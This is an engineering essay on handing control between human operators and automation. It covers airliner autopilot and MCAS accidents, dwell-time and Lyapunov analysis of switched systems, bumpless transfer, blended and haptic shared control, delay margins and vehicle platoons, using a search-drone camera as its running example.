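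This was a partial takeover. The autopilot still controlled pitch but had lost control of roll to a boy who did not know he had it. MiGFlug's *Aeroflot 593* quotes the official investigators as finding that the aircraft had no light or sound to warn the pilots that the clutch had released, and that the crew kept receiving information about the autopilot mode selected earlier. The boy was the first to remark that the aircraft was turning, and the pilots spent several seconds wondering whether it had entered a holding pattern.

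The functions that the autopilot still controlled then made matters worse. A banked wing directs some of its lift sideways, so an aircraft in a steady turn at bank angle φ needs 1/cos φ times its usual lift to hold its height, which is 41% more at 45 degrees and twice as much at 60. The autopilot was still set to hold altitude, so it raised the nose to get the extra lift, and the aircraft slowed towards a stall. Holding altitude automatically becomes dangerous when the autopilot loses control of the ailerons and can no longer keep the wings level. A designer who allows partial takeovers therefore has to check what each remaining automatic function will do when the person mishandles the controls they have taken over.

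The modification that regulators ordered after Nagoya also covered the A310, but it disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled on the wheel, not when someone turned it. In 2006, the FAA made a broader change to its design rules for airliner autopilots. Under the revised rules, a pilot's force against the autopilot must not create a hazard, and disengaging the autopilot must set off both a visible and an audible warning. The warning requirement would not obviously have helped on flight 593, where only one clutch had released and the autopilot as a whole was still on.

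A search drone could fail in the same way, though less dramatically. Suppose the operator pushes the joystick, which stops the search pattern from controlling the gimbal's sideways motion, but the ground station still shows the pattern as running. The camera points in one direction for the next ten minutes, and the map marks the whole hillside as searched.

### Automation that takes control back

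The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS operated only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It tilted the tailplane to lower the nose when a single sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each activation could move the tailplane by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.

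A pilot could interrupt MCAS by pressing the electric trim switch on the control wheel. But each time, if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again and ended the override. A short timeout on a camera also ends the operator's override, but the operator loses only the picture.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta at about 06:20 on 29 October 2018 with one angle-of-attack sensor reading roughly 21 degrees too high. The false reading caused MCAS, an automatic trim system, to push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesian investigators found that the captain trimmed the nose back up more than twenty times. He then gave the controls to the first officer, who pressed the trim switch too briefly to counter MCAS. The aircraft dived into the sea at about 06:32, killing all 189 people on board.

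The false sensor reading set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turned each time MCAS moved the tailplane, but their manuals did not mention MCAS. US investigators later criticised Boeing for testing pilots' reactions to the tailplane movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause.

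On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic trim that was pushing the nose down, one of the protections the NTSB had praised after Nagoya. Boeing bypassed it for MCAS because a pilot would probably be pulling back in the situation MCAS was meant to correct. That reasoning holds if the sensor is accurate, but when the reading was false, the bypass took away the pilots' most instinctive way of stopping the software.

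After the crash, Boeing told pilots that they could stop the movement with two cutout switches. Ethiopia's preliminary report describes how the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019. The aircraft took off from Addis Ababa at 08:38. MCAS pushed the nose down at 08:40:00 and again at 08:40:20, and about fifteen seconds later the crew turned the switches off. When MCAS issued its next command, the tailplane did not move.

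The switches had also cut off the pilots' own electric trim. Their only other way to trim was a wheel turned by hand, but at that speed the air pressed on the tailplane too hard for them to turn it. At 08:41:54 the first officer reported that the manual trim was not working. At 08:43:11 the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, so the power must have been back on. MCAS acted again within ten seconds, and the aircraft hit the ground soon afterwards, killing all 157 people on board. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim, so the pilots could still use their electric trim.

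In November 2020 the FAA approved a redesign of MCAS, which now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the tailplane further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The last two changes would protect a crew even if both sensors failed together, because they limit what the software can do after a pilot has counteracted it.

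### What the investigators could not count

Investigations like these can establish that a mechanism is real. At Nagoya, the commission simulated the tailplane's movement from the recorded flight data, and the result matched the recording closely enough to show that the automation had behaved as designed. At Nogales, recorder data showed the lever in the stop position one second after the transfer. One such well-documented case is enough to justify a design change, particularly a cheap one.

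A single case cannot establish how often this mechanism occurs, because that requires a count of the transfers that went well. The log at Nogales listed 16 lockups since the previous December, and the crash came on the aircraft's 118th flight, but neither number gives a failure rate. The log did not record what caused the lockups, and the NTSB did not report how many of them led a pilot to change consoles. Some operators keep fuller records, including robotaxi companies that report crashes under remote driving.

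Successful takeovers are even harder to count because they rarely lead to an investigation. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the captain used the cutout switches to stop it, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They reported some of the faults in the maintenance log but not their use of the switches. Investigators reconstructed the takeover only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

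## Mathematical analysis: switching control between person and machine

A mathematical analysis can cover every possible sequence of control transfers, including ones nobody has tried, whereas an accident report covers one sequence in detail. But the analysis must first replace the machine and the person with equations.

In control theory, a "switched system" is a machine with several controllers that take turns. Each controller has its own equations, and a switching signal records which one is active at each moment. The theory therefore fits traded control, but simultaneous control needs different mathematics. In *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1993) included a human operator among the things that could choose the active controller.

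### Two stable controllers that fail when they alternate

Suppose the search drone's camera should point at a fixed spot on the hillside. Let x be its sideways error in degrees and y its vertical error. The automation and the operator both try to bring x and y to zero. When the automation is in control, the errors change at the rates

x′ = −0.1x + y
y′ = −10x − 0.1y

and when the operator is in control, they change at the rates

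x′ = −0.1x + 10y
y′ = −x − 0.1y.

In matrix form these are A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] and A₂ = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]]. The −0.1 terms shrink the error. The other terms turn an error along one axis into an error along the other, so the spot circles the middle of the picture as it drifts inwards. These numbers keep the arithmetic short, though a competent designer would not let the two axes of a gimbal interfere this strongly.

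Each controller is stable on its own. Under either one, the spot goes round once every two seconds, and its path shrinks to a tenth of its original size in about 23 seconds. The path is an ellipse about three times as long as it is wide, with its long axis vertical under the automation and horizontal under the operator.

Now let control change hands every quarter turn, or about every 0.5 seconds, starting with a sideways error of a tenth of a degree.

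| Time | In control until then | Sideways error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 0.10° | 0° |
| 0.50 s | Automation | 0° | −0.30° |
| 0.99 s | Operator | −0.91° | 0° |
| 1.49 s | Automation | 0° | 2.72° |
| 1.99 s | Operator | 8.20° | 0° |

Each controller pushes the error outwards for a quarter turn and would pull it back in over the next quarter. Switching every quarter turn replaces the inward part with the other controller's outward part, so the error grows about ninefold every half turn.

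A quarter turn under the automation followed by one under the operator multiplies the sideways error by −9.05 and the vertical error by −0.09, so any starting error with even a slight sideways part eventually grows. An engineer could create this pattern by accident with a sensible-sounding rule that switches controllers whenever one of the two errors reaches zero, because that rule can switch after each quarter turn.

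In *Hybrid Systems, Lecture 6*, Nõmm (2015) gives students the same system running ten times faster, with a rule that picks the controller from the signs of the two errors, and asks them to find a change that makes it stable. Swapping the two controllers is enough. Each controller then runs only during the quarter turns in which it moves the system inward, and the error shrinks by a factor of eleven every half turn, much faster than under either controller alone.

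### How long each controller must stay in charge

Designers can't count on a person to switch at helpful moments, so they look for a condition that holds whatever the timing. The usual one is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time one controller must stay in charge before the next switch.

The derivation uses an energy function, also known as a Lyapunov function. This is a number that is zero when the error is zero, positive otherwise, and falls steadily while a particular controller is in charge. It need not be physical energy. For the automation, V₁ = 10x² + y² works. Its rate of change is 20x·x′ + 2y·y′, and substituting the automation's equations gives

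V₁′ = −2x² − 0.2y² = −0.2V₁.

The energy therefore decays at a rate of λ = 0.2 per second. For the operator, V₂ = x² + 10y² decays at the same rate.

The difficulty comes at the switch, when the error stays the same but may have a higher value under the new controller's energy function. For example, a purely vertical error of one degree has V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 10. The largest factor by which a switch in either direction can increase the value is μ = 10.

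If each controller stays in charge for a time τ, the energy shrinks by a factor of e^(−λτ) and then grows by at most μ at the switch. It falls from each switch to the next if μe^(−λτ) < 1, which means

τ > ln μ / λ.

In the example, ln 10 / 0.2 is 11.5 seconds. With 12 seconds between switches the energy falls by at least 9% each time, and with 20 seconds by at least 82%.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Switching every half turn, about once a second, is harmless here because either controller reverses the sign of any error in that time and shrinks it slightly, but this works only if the timing is precise. With switches 23 quarter turns apart, or 11.4 seconds, the error still grows by about 2% with each pair of switches. So for these two controllers, 11.5 seconds is only slightly longer than the worst timing requires. For other controllers, the formula can give a much longer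 wait than necessary, because μ and λ depend on which energy functions the engineer chooses.

A fixed minimum is awkward for an operator who needs to correct the camera twice in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that such bursts are acceptable if they are rare. In any interval of length T, they require the number of switches N to satisfy

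N ≤ N₀ + T/τₐ,

where τₐ is the average dwell time and N₀, the "chatter bound", is an allowance for bursts. They proved that stable linear controllers always have some average dwell time long enough to make the error die away, however large the allowance. With τₐ = 12 seconds and N₀ = 4, the operator and the automation could exchange control nine times in a minute, with several of those switches close together.

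Each switch in a burst can still multiply the energy by μ. In the example, two badly timed switches raise the energy almost a hundredfold and the error about ninefold before both decay. The theorem guarantees that the error eventually vanishes, but the hiker may have left the camera's view by then.

The formula ln μ / λ works for the average time between switches because its derivation depends only on the number of switches. A sharper minimum calculated by other means may not work as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a fixed minimum guarantees stability but an average of the same length does not. Bench tests that alternate control on a regular schedule can also mislead. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025)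 argues that a system that is stable under every repeating pattern may still be unstable under an irregular one.

A driver who needs the wheel now can't sensibly be made to wait, but the handback can be delayed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies this idea to two automatic controllers. The vehicle can leave its high-performance controller for a more cautious one, but returns only after the cautious one has been in charge for the dwell time. The same rule would let an operator take over the camera at any moment and delay only its return to automatic control. If the operator may also take over again immediately after the handback, the manual period has to be long enough for both switches, which is 23 seconds in the example.

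Engineers can also remove the need to wait by finding a single energy function that decays under both controllers. In that case μ is 1, so ln μ is zero and any switching is safe. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Lin and Antsaklis, 2009) describes how to search for such a function by solving a set of matrix inequalities. One always exists when the controllers are stable and their matrices commute, meaning that A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. However, the search needs equations for both controllers, which are hard to obtain when one of them is a person.

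Branicky's method uses the error rather than timing to test stability. The system stays stable if, each time a controller takes charge, its own energy is lower than when it last gave up control. The quarter-turn example fails this test. Starting from a sideways error of one degree, the automation's energy rises from about 9 when it gives up the camera to about 820 when it gets the camera back. A ground station could make this comparison before each handback and refuse any that fail.

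All of these results assume that both controllers have the same target, which is reasonable when both are keeping a car in its lane. But the drone's operator usually takes over the camera to point it somewhere else, so each switch changes the target as well as the controller. If the orange patch is 40 degrees away from the angle the search pattern requires, the automation starts with a 40-degree error at handback, however long anyone has waited.

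### Transferring control without a jump

Bumpless transfer prevents the command from jumping at the moment of the switch. Suppose the operator is turning the camera at 4 degrees per second and releases it 20 degrees short of the angle the search pattern requires. A typical pointing controller calculates its turning speed as

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt,

where e is the current error. The first term responds to that error. The second, the integral, adds up the error over time in order to remove small offsets that would otherwise persist.

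With K_p = 0.5, the first term alone gives 10 degrees per second. The integral term can add much more. If K_i is 0.1 and the integral kept running for 30 seconds while the operator held the camera about 20 degrees away, that term would reach 60 degrees per second. The first automatic command would then be 70 degrees per second, and the picture would whip sideways.

An engineer can prevent this in three steps:

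1. While the operator is in control, the idle controller tracks the active command. It receives the turning speed that the gimbal is actually getting, and compares this with its own output.
2. At handback, the software resets the integral to make the two outputs equal. The operator's command is 4 and the first term is 10, so the integral becomes −6. The automation starts at 4 degrees per second and gathers speed smoothly from there.
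3. If a difference remains, for example because the gimbal has reached its speed limit, the software either blocks the switch until the difference is small or ramps from one command to the other.

Unlike a block, a ramp always finishes on time, but the person and the machine both affect the motion during the ramp, so it is briefly a form of simultaneous control. The ramp also delays full control, which matters more for a car than for a camera.

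A smooth transfer is harder to achieve when the operator takes over than when the operator hands control back, because software can reset the controller's integral term but cannot move the operator's hand. A joystick with a centring spring starts at zero, so a camera that was turning steadily stops abruptly when the operator takes control. The designer can avoid this by adding the stick's movement to the last automatic command and gradually reducing that command to zero. A lever that stays where it was left, like the one at Nogales, needs either a motor to move it into position or a check that blocks the transfer when the lever is out of position.

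Smooth switching has limits as a goal. When the crew at Nagoya disconnected the autopilots, the tailplane did not jump, so they took over with it set almost fully nose-up. A smooth switch does not guarantee stability either. In *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems*, Carmona, Freire and colleagues studied systems made of two stable parts whose equations agree at the boundary. Such a system can be unstable even though nothing jumps when it crosses that boundary.

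### Two ways to time a steering handover

A driver may correct the steering and let go several times in a minute, so a minimum dwell time matters more in a car than in most aircraft. In *The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver*, Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo (2016) calculated one for a driver who sees an obstacle, such as road damage, and takes over the steering to change lanes while cruise control holds the speed.

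One study modelled the switching between driver and automation as a hybrid automaton, a set of modes with equations for the motion in each and rules for moving between them. In the automated mode, a lane-keeping controller corrected the sideways error it predicted 50 metres ahead. In the manual mode, a simulated driver corrected the error predicted 15 metres ahead, with a delay for reactions and muscles. Solving a set of matrix inequalities gave an average dwell time (the average time between switches) of 5.13 seconds.

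They then simulated a three-metre lane change. When control switched once a second, the steering torque and the sideways acceleration kept oscillating. With periods of 5, 15 and 10 seconds, which average 10, the oscillations died away. These runs agree with the calculation but do not locate the boundary, since a true minimum anywhere between 1 and 10 seconds would have given the same results.

Because the condition applies to the average period, the designer has some freedom in dividing the time between automated and manual control. *The design and analysis of steering interactions* (Kaustubh, 2014), the master's thesis behind this work, set the automated period at 1.5 seconds, so the manual period must last at least 2 × 5.13 − 1.5, or 8.76 seconds. A driver who grabbed the wheel every three seconds on a stretch of broken road would violate the condition, but one quick swerve on a long drive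 would not, because the automation has already been steering for minutes.

The timing of the takeover within the manoeuvre also affected the result. At 100 km/h, a driver model that reacted strongly to errors oscillated severely if it took over 10 seconds or more into the lane change. Looking further ahead helped, although the longer of the two distances compared, 18 metres, is only about two-thirds of a second of travel at that speed.

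Kalabić and Di Cairano (2019), in *Smooth Transitions in Shared Control Using Constraint-Admissible Sets*, based the handover on the state of the car rather than elapsed time. Their system, developed at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), has no button for changing modes. The driver steers, and software selects automatic lane keeping, automatic lane changing or driver control based on the car's position and motion.

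The software first needs limits for a smooth handback. The car must be within 0.5 metres of the lane centre and moving sideways at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The pinion, the gear that moves the steering rack, must be within 5 degrees of centre and turning at no more than 10 degrees per second.

A car that meets these limits at one instant may soon break them. For example, a car that is 0.4 metres left of centre and drifting left at 0.4 metres per second is within the limits, but it will cross the 0.5-metre limit in a quarter of a second unless the steering reverses the drift first. Kalabić and Di Cairano therefore calculated the maximal admissible set, which contains every starting state from which the automatic controller will keep the car within all the limits from then on.

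They build this set in advance. They start with the states that meet the limits now, remove those that would break a limit after one time step under automatic control, then those that would break one after two steps, and so on. Because the controller is stable, the process ends after finitely many steps. The result is a list of linear inequalities, Hx ≤ h, so the car's computer can test a handback with a little arithmetic instead of simulating the future.

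The system returns control to the driver when the car leaves a second set, built from limits twice as wide. The gap between the two sets stops control from switching rapidly back and forth at a boundary. Hespanha and Morse used a similar margin, known as hysteresis, to keep switching slow on average.

In a driving simulator at 80 km/h, handing back control as soon as the car met the limits typically produced about twice as much force on the wheel as waiting for the admissible set, and the switch felt jerky. The sets also helped identify what the driver wanted. With them, the software recognised a rapid turn of the wheel as a takeover, whereas without them it mistook a larger turn, made just as rapidly, for a request to change lanes. These demonstrations are individual runs, without statistics across drivers, so they show that the method can work but not how often it misinterprets drivers.

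A search drone could use the same check. The ground station would return the camera to the search pattern only if the automation could keep the picture steady from the camera's current angle and turning speed. If a handback failed, the station would show the operator which way to move the stick.

### Handing over before the controls reach their limits

Dwell times and admissible sets help most when the automation is working properly. If a fault is making it fail, the person has to take over, and a good signal would come before the automation has used up its ability to respond. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested a signal called "capacity for maneuver". For one control surface with command u and limit u_max, the remaining capacity is

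c = 1 − |u|/u_max.

An elevator deflected to three-quarters of its limit has c = 0.25. At c = 0, the autopilot can command more deflection, but the elevator does not move any further.

The takeover signal depends on how quickly this capacity changes. The researchers simulated normal flight and measured the average rate of change, m, and its standard deviation, s. If r is the current rate, they calculate

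F = (r − m)/(3s)

and smooth it to imitate the lag in human perception. The pilot should take over when the smoothed value reaches 1 in either direction, which means that the capacity is changing in a way that normal flight would almost never produce.

Fifteen people, nearly all without professional flying experience, tried this with a joystick and a laptop. An autopilot kept a ball inside a moving circle until a simulated fault made the aircraft more sluggish and added a 0.2-second delay. A sound then signaled the participant to take over, either immediately, late, or when the capacity signal reached its threshold. Both error columns use the researchers' own scale, on which lower is better. The last column compares the ten seconds after the fault with the ten seconds before it.

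| Alert | Sound after fault | Person in control after fault | Tracking error | Rise in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, autopilot only | – | – | 478 | – |
| Immediate | 0 s | 0.98 s | 354 | 82 |
| Capacity signal | 1.1 s | 2.12 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 6.64 s | 383 | 216 |

Any takeover was better than none. The capacity signal and the immediate alert had practically equal tracking error, given standard errors of about 15. Eraslan and colleagues rely more on the last column, which they call a bumpless transfer metric, and conclude that the capacity signal gave the smoothest transfer.

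However, the metric does not isolate the transfer, because its ten-second window starts at the fault rather than at the takeover. In the late condition, the failing autopilot was still flying for more than six of those ten seconds, so much of the score of 216 reflects the delay. The problem is worse in a second test, with a milder fault and only three participants. There the late takeover came 11.06 seconds after the fault, so the window did not include the transfer, yet the late condition had the best score of the three conditions, 196 against 203 and 209.

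The experiment also did not test the theory's assumption that pilots can sense remaining capacity, because software calculated the threshold and participants responded to a sound. The results support using capacity as an alarm, particularly for a harsh fault, where waiting 1.1 seconds did no measurable harm. But capacity should not be the only measure of success. The autopilot flying alone had the most capacity left in both tests because it was barely using the controls to correct the fault.

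In another experiment, an adaptive autopilot flew a simulated F-16 fighter and ten of the same people never took over. Instead, they used a lever to set how firmly the autopilot should hold back from the limits of the controls. Holding back preserves capacity but makes the aircraft follow its commands less closely. Two faults left the controls with 20% and then 15% of their normal effect. On a normalised scale, the aircraft kept a capacity of 1.16 with the participants' settings, or 1.21 when the autopilot also received an estimate of the fault's severity. With three autopilots working alone, it kept between 0.81 and 0.92.

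This kind of intervention avoids the switching problem because the same controller stays in charge throughout. But the comparison favored the participants. One of the autopilots they were compared with had the same adjustable setting fixed at 50, while participants could choose only from 1 to 20 and had learned good values in training. The experiment therefore does not show that a person does better than a well-chosen fixed setting. The severity estimate also came from the software, with a deliberate error, rather than from the participants.

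### When the person is not a fixed controller

To calculate a dwell time, an engineer has to represent the driver with one fixed set of equations. The 5.13-second figure is for a driver model with a gain of 1, where gain is how strongly the driver responds to an error. Kaustubh and colleagues also varied the gain while requiring the car to stay within 0.3 metres of its path. The gain they could use fell from 2 at 90 km/h to 1.2 at 120 km/h. They describe a high gain as stressed driving and a low gain as relaxed driving, so in their model, driving is safest when drivers become more relaxed as they go faster. Measurements of real drivers are needed to find out whether they do this.

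Pilots certainly adjust. In the crossover model, which Eraslan and colleagues describe, pilots change their own responses to suit the aircraft, so that the two together behave in roughly the same way whatever the aircraft is like. Around the frequencies that matter for control, the combination has the form

ω_c e^(−jωτ) / jω,

where ω_c measures how aggressively the pilot corrects errors and τ is the total delay. This loop is stable only if ω_cτ is less than π/2. An operator with ω_c = 3 per second can tolerate a delay of 0.52 seconds. If reaction time and a slow video link add up to 0.6 seconds, the operator has to soften their corrections to below about 2.6 per second or the camera will swing ever more widely. Operators who move a little and then wait, as Sheridan observed with remote arms, are changing their method altogether.

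An operator who does not adapt to the delay is an unstable controller, and the usual advice about dwell time is then wrong. Lin and Antsaklis point out that a system with an unstable controller can fail because that controller stays active too long or because control switches too often. If a rule made the operator keep control of the camera for at least 23 seconds, the error would have that long to grow.

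Adaptation can also lengthen the minimum wait between switches when both controllers are stable. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) replaces λ in the dwell-time formula with λ minus a term that increases with the speed of adaptation. If adaptation cancels half the decay rate in the camera example, the minimum doubles from 11.5 to 23 seconds. If it cancels all of it, no dwell time guarantees stability. Delay reduces the decay rate in a similar way. In the simulations, the minimum rose steadily as the delay grew. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* derives conditions for the case where the signal to switch also arrives late, as it does at a drone's ground station.

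In the capacity experiments, Eraslan and colleagues ran one pilot model with the same alert times they gave people, so the two can be compared directly. With the harsh fault, the participants' tracking errors were 6% to 11% larger than the model's. With the mild fault they were 8% to 21% smaller, though this result comes from only three people. The model predicts average error respectably, but a stability guarantee depends on the worst case. Because the model was too optimistic about one fault and too pessimistic about the other, these results don't establish a safety margin that could be added to its predictions. Eraslan and colleagues also warn that the standard models describe steady conditions and may fail in an anomaly, which is when pilots are most likely to take over.

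The MERL handback test avoids much of this problem because it needs no model of how the driver steers. Once the automation is steering, the calculation uses only the equations for the automation and the car. But it assumes the driver applies no force to the wheel, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who keeps hold of it.

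## Mathematical analysis: person and machine in control together

A driver who keeps hold of the wheel after a handback shares control with the automation. A minimum dwell time no longer helps keep the system stable, because both steer at the same time. Stability depends instead on how their commands combine.

The simplest way to combine the two commands is a blend, u = αu_human + (1 − α)u_machine, where α is the person's share. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) sets α to 0.5 as a rule of thumb. Traded control is the special case in which α is always either 0 or 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out.

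### Two good commands with a bad average

A blend can fail even though either party would succeed alone. Let x and y again be the sideways and vertical errors of the search drone's camera, in degrees. With the operator in sole control, suppose they change at the rates

x′ = −x + 10y
y′ = −y

and with the automation in sole control, at the rates

x′ = −x
y′ = 10x − y.

In matrix form these are A₁ = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]]. An eigenvalue of such a matrix is a rate at which errors grow if it is positive or die away if it is negative. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue −1, so both controllers are stable. When the operator is in control, a vertical error of 0.1° pushes the camera sideways while it lasts. The sideways error peaks at 0.37° after one second and then dies away too. When the automation is in control, the same happens with the axes swapped.

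If each command is proportional to the errors, blending the commands also averages the matrices. An equal blend gives

½A₁ + ½A₂ = [[−1, 5], [5, −1]],

which has eigenvalues of −6 and +4. A vertical error now creates a sideways error, which creates more vertical error. Neither party had this loop alone. An error of 0.1° on both axes grows to 5.5° in one second.

Adjusting the weight α hardly helps. The eigenvalues are −1 ± 10√(α(1 − α)), and one of them is positive whenever α is between about 0.01 and 0.99. The camera is therefore unstable even when the operator gives the automation only a 2% share of the command.

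Trading control would work here. If the two parties alternated every four seconds, the error would roughly halve in each eight-second round. By contrast, the pair of controllers that failed when they alternated every quarter turn is stable under every fixed blend. A designer therefore can't test only trading or only blending and assume that the other is safe. Both are stable if a single energy function decays under each controller. The function then decays whichever controller is active, and its rate of change under a blend is a weighted average of two negative numbers.

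Blending can also fail when stability is not the problem. If a driver steers two metres to the left of a rock and the automation steers two metres to the right, an equal blend of the two commands sends the vehicle into the rock. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the set of safe commands around obstacles is nonconvex, so a point between two safe commands may be unsafe. A harmless version of this problem occurs with a camera. If the operator's command is to look 40 degrees to the left and the search pattern's command is to look straight down, an equal blend points the camera 20 degrees to the left and may show neither place.

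*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) traces the problem to the order of the steps. The automation first picks its single best plan without considering the operator, and the software then averages that plan with the operator's input. If the automation had kept a slightly worse path to the left of the rock as an alternative, it could have helped the driver follow that path.

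Guler and colleagues keep the blend but check its result. Let h be the distance from a robot arm to the nearest obstacle, minus a safety margin. Their software allows a small movement only if the change in h satisfies

Δh + γh + βh³ ≥ 0,

where γ and β are positive constants. The arm may approach an obstacle, but by less and less as the spare distance runs out. Leaving out the cubic term and taking γ = 0.2, an arm with 50 cm to spare can close by 10 cm in one step, and an arm with 5 cm to spare can close by 1 cm.

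In simulations and in a virtual-reality study with ten people, the arm spent less time too close to obstacles with this filter, and the participants preferred sharing control with it. The software meets the condition only approximately. The filter also doesn't settle disagreements between the operator and the automation about how to get past the rock. An arm can stop in front of the rock until they agree, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving.

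### Two parties on one wheel

When software blends two commands, the operator sees only the result. Haptic shared control lets the operator feel the machine's command as well, because person and machine push on the same wheel or stick. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, built such a steering wheel for a driving simulator. Its motor resists the driver about as firmly as a person's arms would. Drivers override it by tightening their grip and tensing opposing muscles, which stiffens their arms, and yield to it by relaxing with their hands still on the wheel.

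A model with two springs shows why a stiff grip works as an override. Suppose the driver pulls the wheel towards the angle θ_h with stiffness k_h, and the motor pulls it towards θ_a with stiffness k_a. The wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

k_h(θ_h − θ) = k_a(θ − θ_a),

which gives

θ = (k_hθ_h + k_aθ_a)/(k_h + k_a).

This is a blend with α = k_h/(k_h + k_a), and the driver changes α by tensing or relaxing their muscles. Suppose the driver steers toward 10 degrees left and the automation toward 10 degrees right.

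| Stiffness of the driver's arms compared with the motor | Driver's share α | Where the wheel settles |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.2 | 6° right |
| Equal | 0.5 | Straight ahead |
| Four times | 0.8 | 6° left |
| Nine times | 0.9 | 8° left |

In this model, the driver never has full control of the wheel, however hard they grip it. A designer who wants the driver always to be able to override the automation must also limit the motor's force. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching racing skills, makes the strength of the automation an explicit setting. At the highest level, the software cancels the driver's influence on the wheel.

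Haptic sharing still blends the driver's steering with the automation's, so the average of the two can still send the vehicle into the rock. Bhardwaj and colleagues reduce this danger by having the automation plan a new path every 0.3 seconds from the wheel's actual angle. Once the driver has pulled the wheel to the left, a path to the left is usually easier for the automation as well.

The wheel's motor, like the camera's pointing controller, has an integral term, so it pushes harder the longer the driver holds the wheel away from the automation's angle. The integral resets only after the wheel has matched that angle for five samples in a row. At Nagoya, the autopilot's opposition to the pilots built up in a similar way, but through a tailplane they could not feel. A driver with a haptic wheel can feel the push growing and tell that the automation is steering toward a different angle.

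### How much delay the loop can take

A remote operator cannot rely on this sense of touch, because delayed force feedback can itself make the loop unstable, as Sheridan described for remote arms. Delay also causes trouble when the operator only watches video. Two properties of the loop let an engineer estimate how much delay is too much.

Imagine an error that swings steadily back and forth. At one frequency, the crossover frequency ω_c, the loop's correction is exactly as large as the error. If that correction arrives late enough, it pushes in the same direction as the error and keeps the swing going. The phase margin φ is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that would bring the loop to this point. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ω_cτ, so the longest tolerable delay is

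τ_max = φ/ω_c,

with φ in radians. A margin of 45° is 0.785 radians. A loop with this margin tolerates about 0.26 seconds of delay if it crosses over at 3 radians per second, and about 0.79 seconds at 1 radian per second. The crossover model of a pilot follows the same rule with a margin of 90°, which is why it tolerated 0.52 seconds at the faster rate.

This is one reason to limit remote control to slow motion. Suppose a remote driver corrects a car's position over about 5 metres of road at any speed, so that ω_c is the speed divided by 5 metres. The crossover is then 3 radians per second at 54 km/h and 1 radian per second at 18 km/h. At both speeds, the tolerable delay is the time the car takes to travel 3.9 metres. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the driver would lose control at 54 km/h but keep it at 18 km/h. The rule gives only the limit of stability, and a car close to that limit already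 weaves. It also assumes a constant delay, while delays on a mobile network vary.

Sharing control with automation on the vehicle can make delay less harmful, because the automation reacts to its own sensors at once. Suppose the operator and the automation both aim the camera at the same spot, and each would correct errors at a rate of 3 per second alone. If only the operator's command is late, the error obeys

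x′(t) = −3(1 − α)x(t) − 3αx(t − τ).

| Operator's share α | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 s |
| 0.8 | 0.78 s |
| 0.6 | 1.71 s |
| 0.5 or less | Any |

At half or less, the automation's immediate corrections always outweigh the operator's late ones. This protection disappears if the delay affects the combined command.

*Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy* (Provan and Sohége, 2018) found the same contrast in simulations of a car making a double lane change, with one computer controller acting as the driver and another as the automation. When the driver's signal was one or two seconds late, a blend that mostly followed the automation performed best. When the combined signal was half a second late, every scheme failed catastrophically, whether it blended the commands or switched between them.

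The simulations also showed that, in normal use, blending seldom passed on either party's full command, so a controller with a good solution could not carry it out exactly. Blending did steer more smoothly, whereas switching made the car's heading swing sharply from side to side. Provan and Sohége conclude that the automation should have most of the control if it is accurate. Their experiments favour that conclusion, because only the simulated driver was at fault in two of the four.

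### Cars leaving a platoon

In a platoon, cars exchange data by radio and follow each other much more closely than human drivers would. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites field tests with gaps of half a second, compared with one to two seconds in ordinary traffic. A driver who takes over to leave the motorway may find such a gap frightening and brake hard, which endangers the cars behind.

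A line of cars is string-stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the next. If each car passes on 90% of a swing in the gap, the swing shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten cars. At 110%, it grows to 2.6 times its original size, even though each car eventually settles down.

Wang and colleagues simulated a platoon in which every car blends its driver's acceleration with the automation's. The simulated driver targets a wider gap, responds only to the current motion of the car ahead, and ignores the cars behind. The automation receives the planned motion of the car ahead, predicts how its own driver will respond to each possible command, and chooses accordingly. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other reacts.

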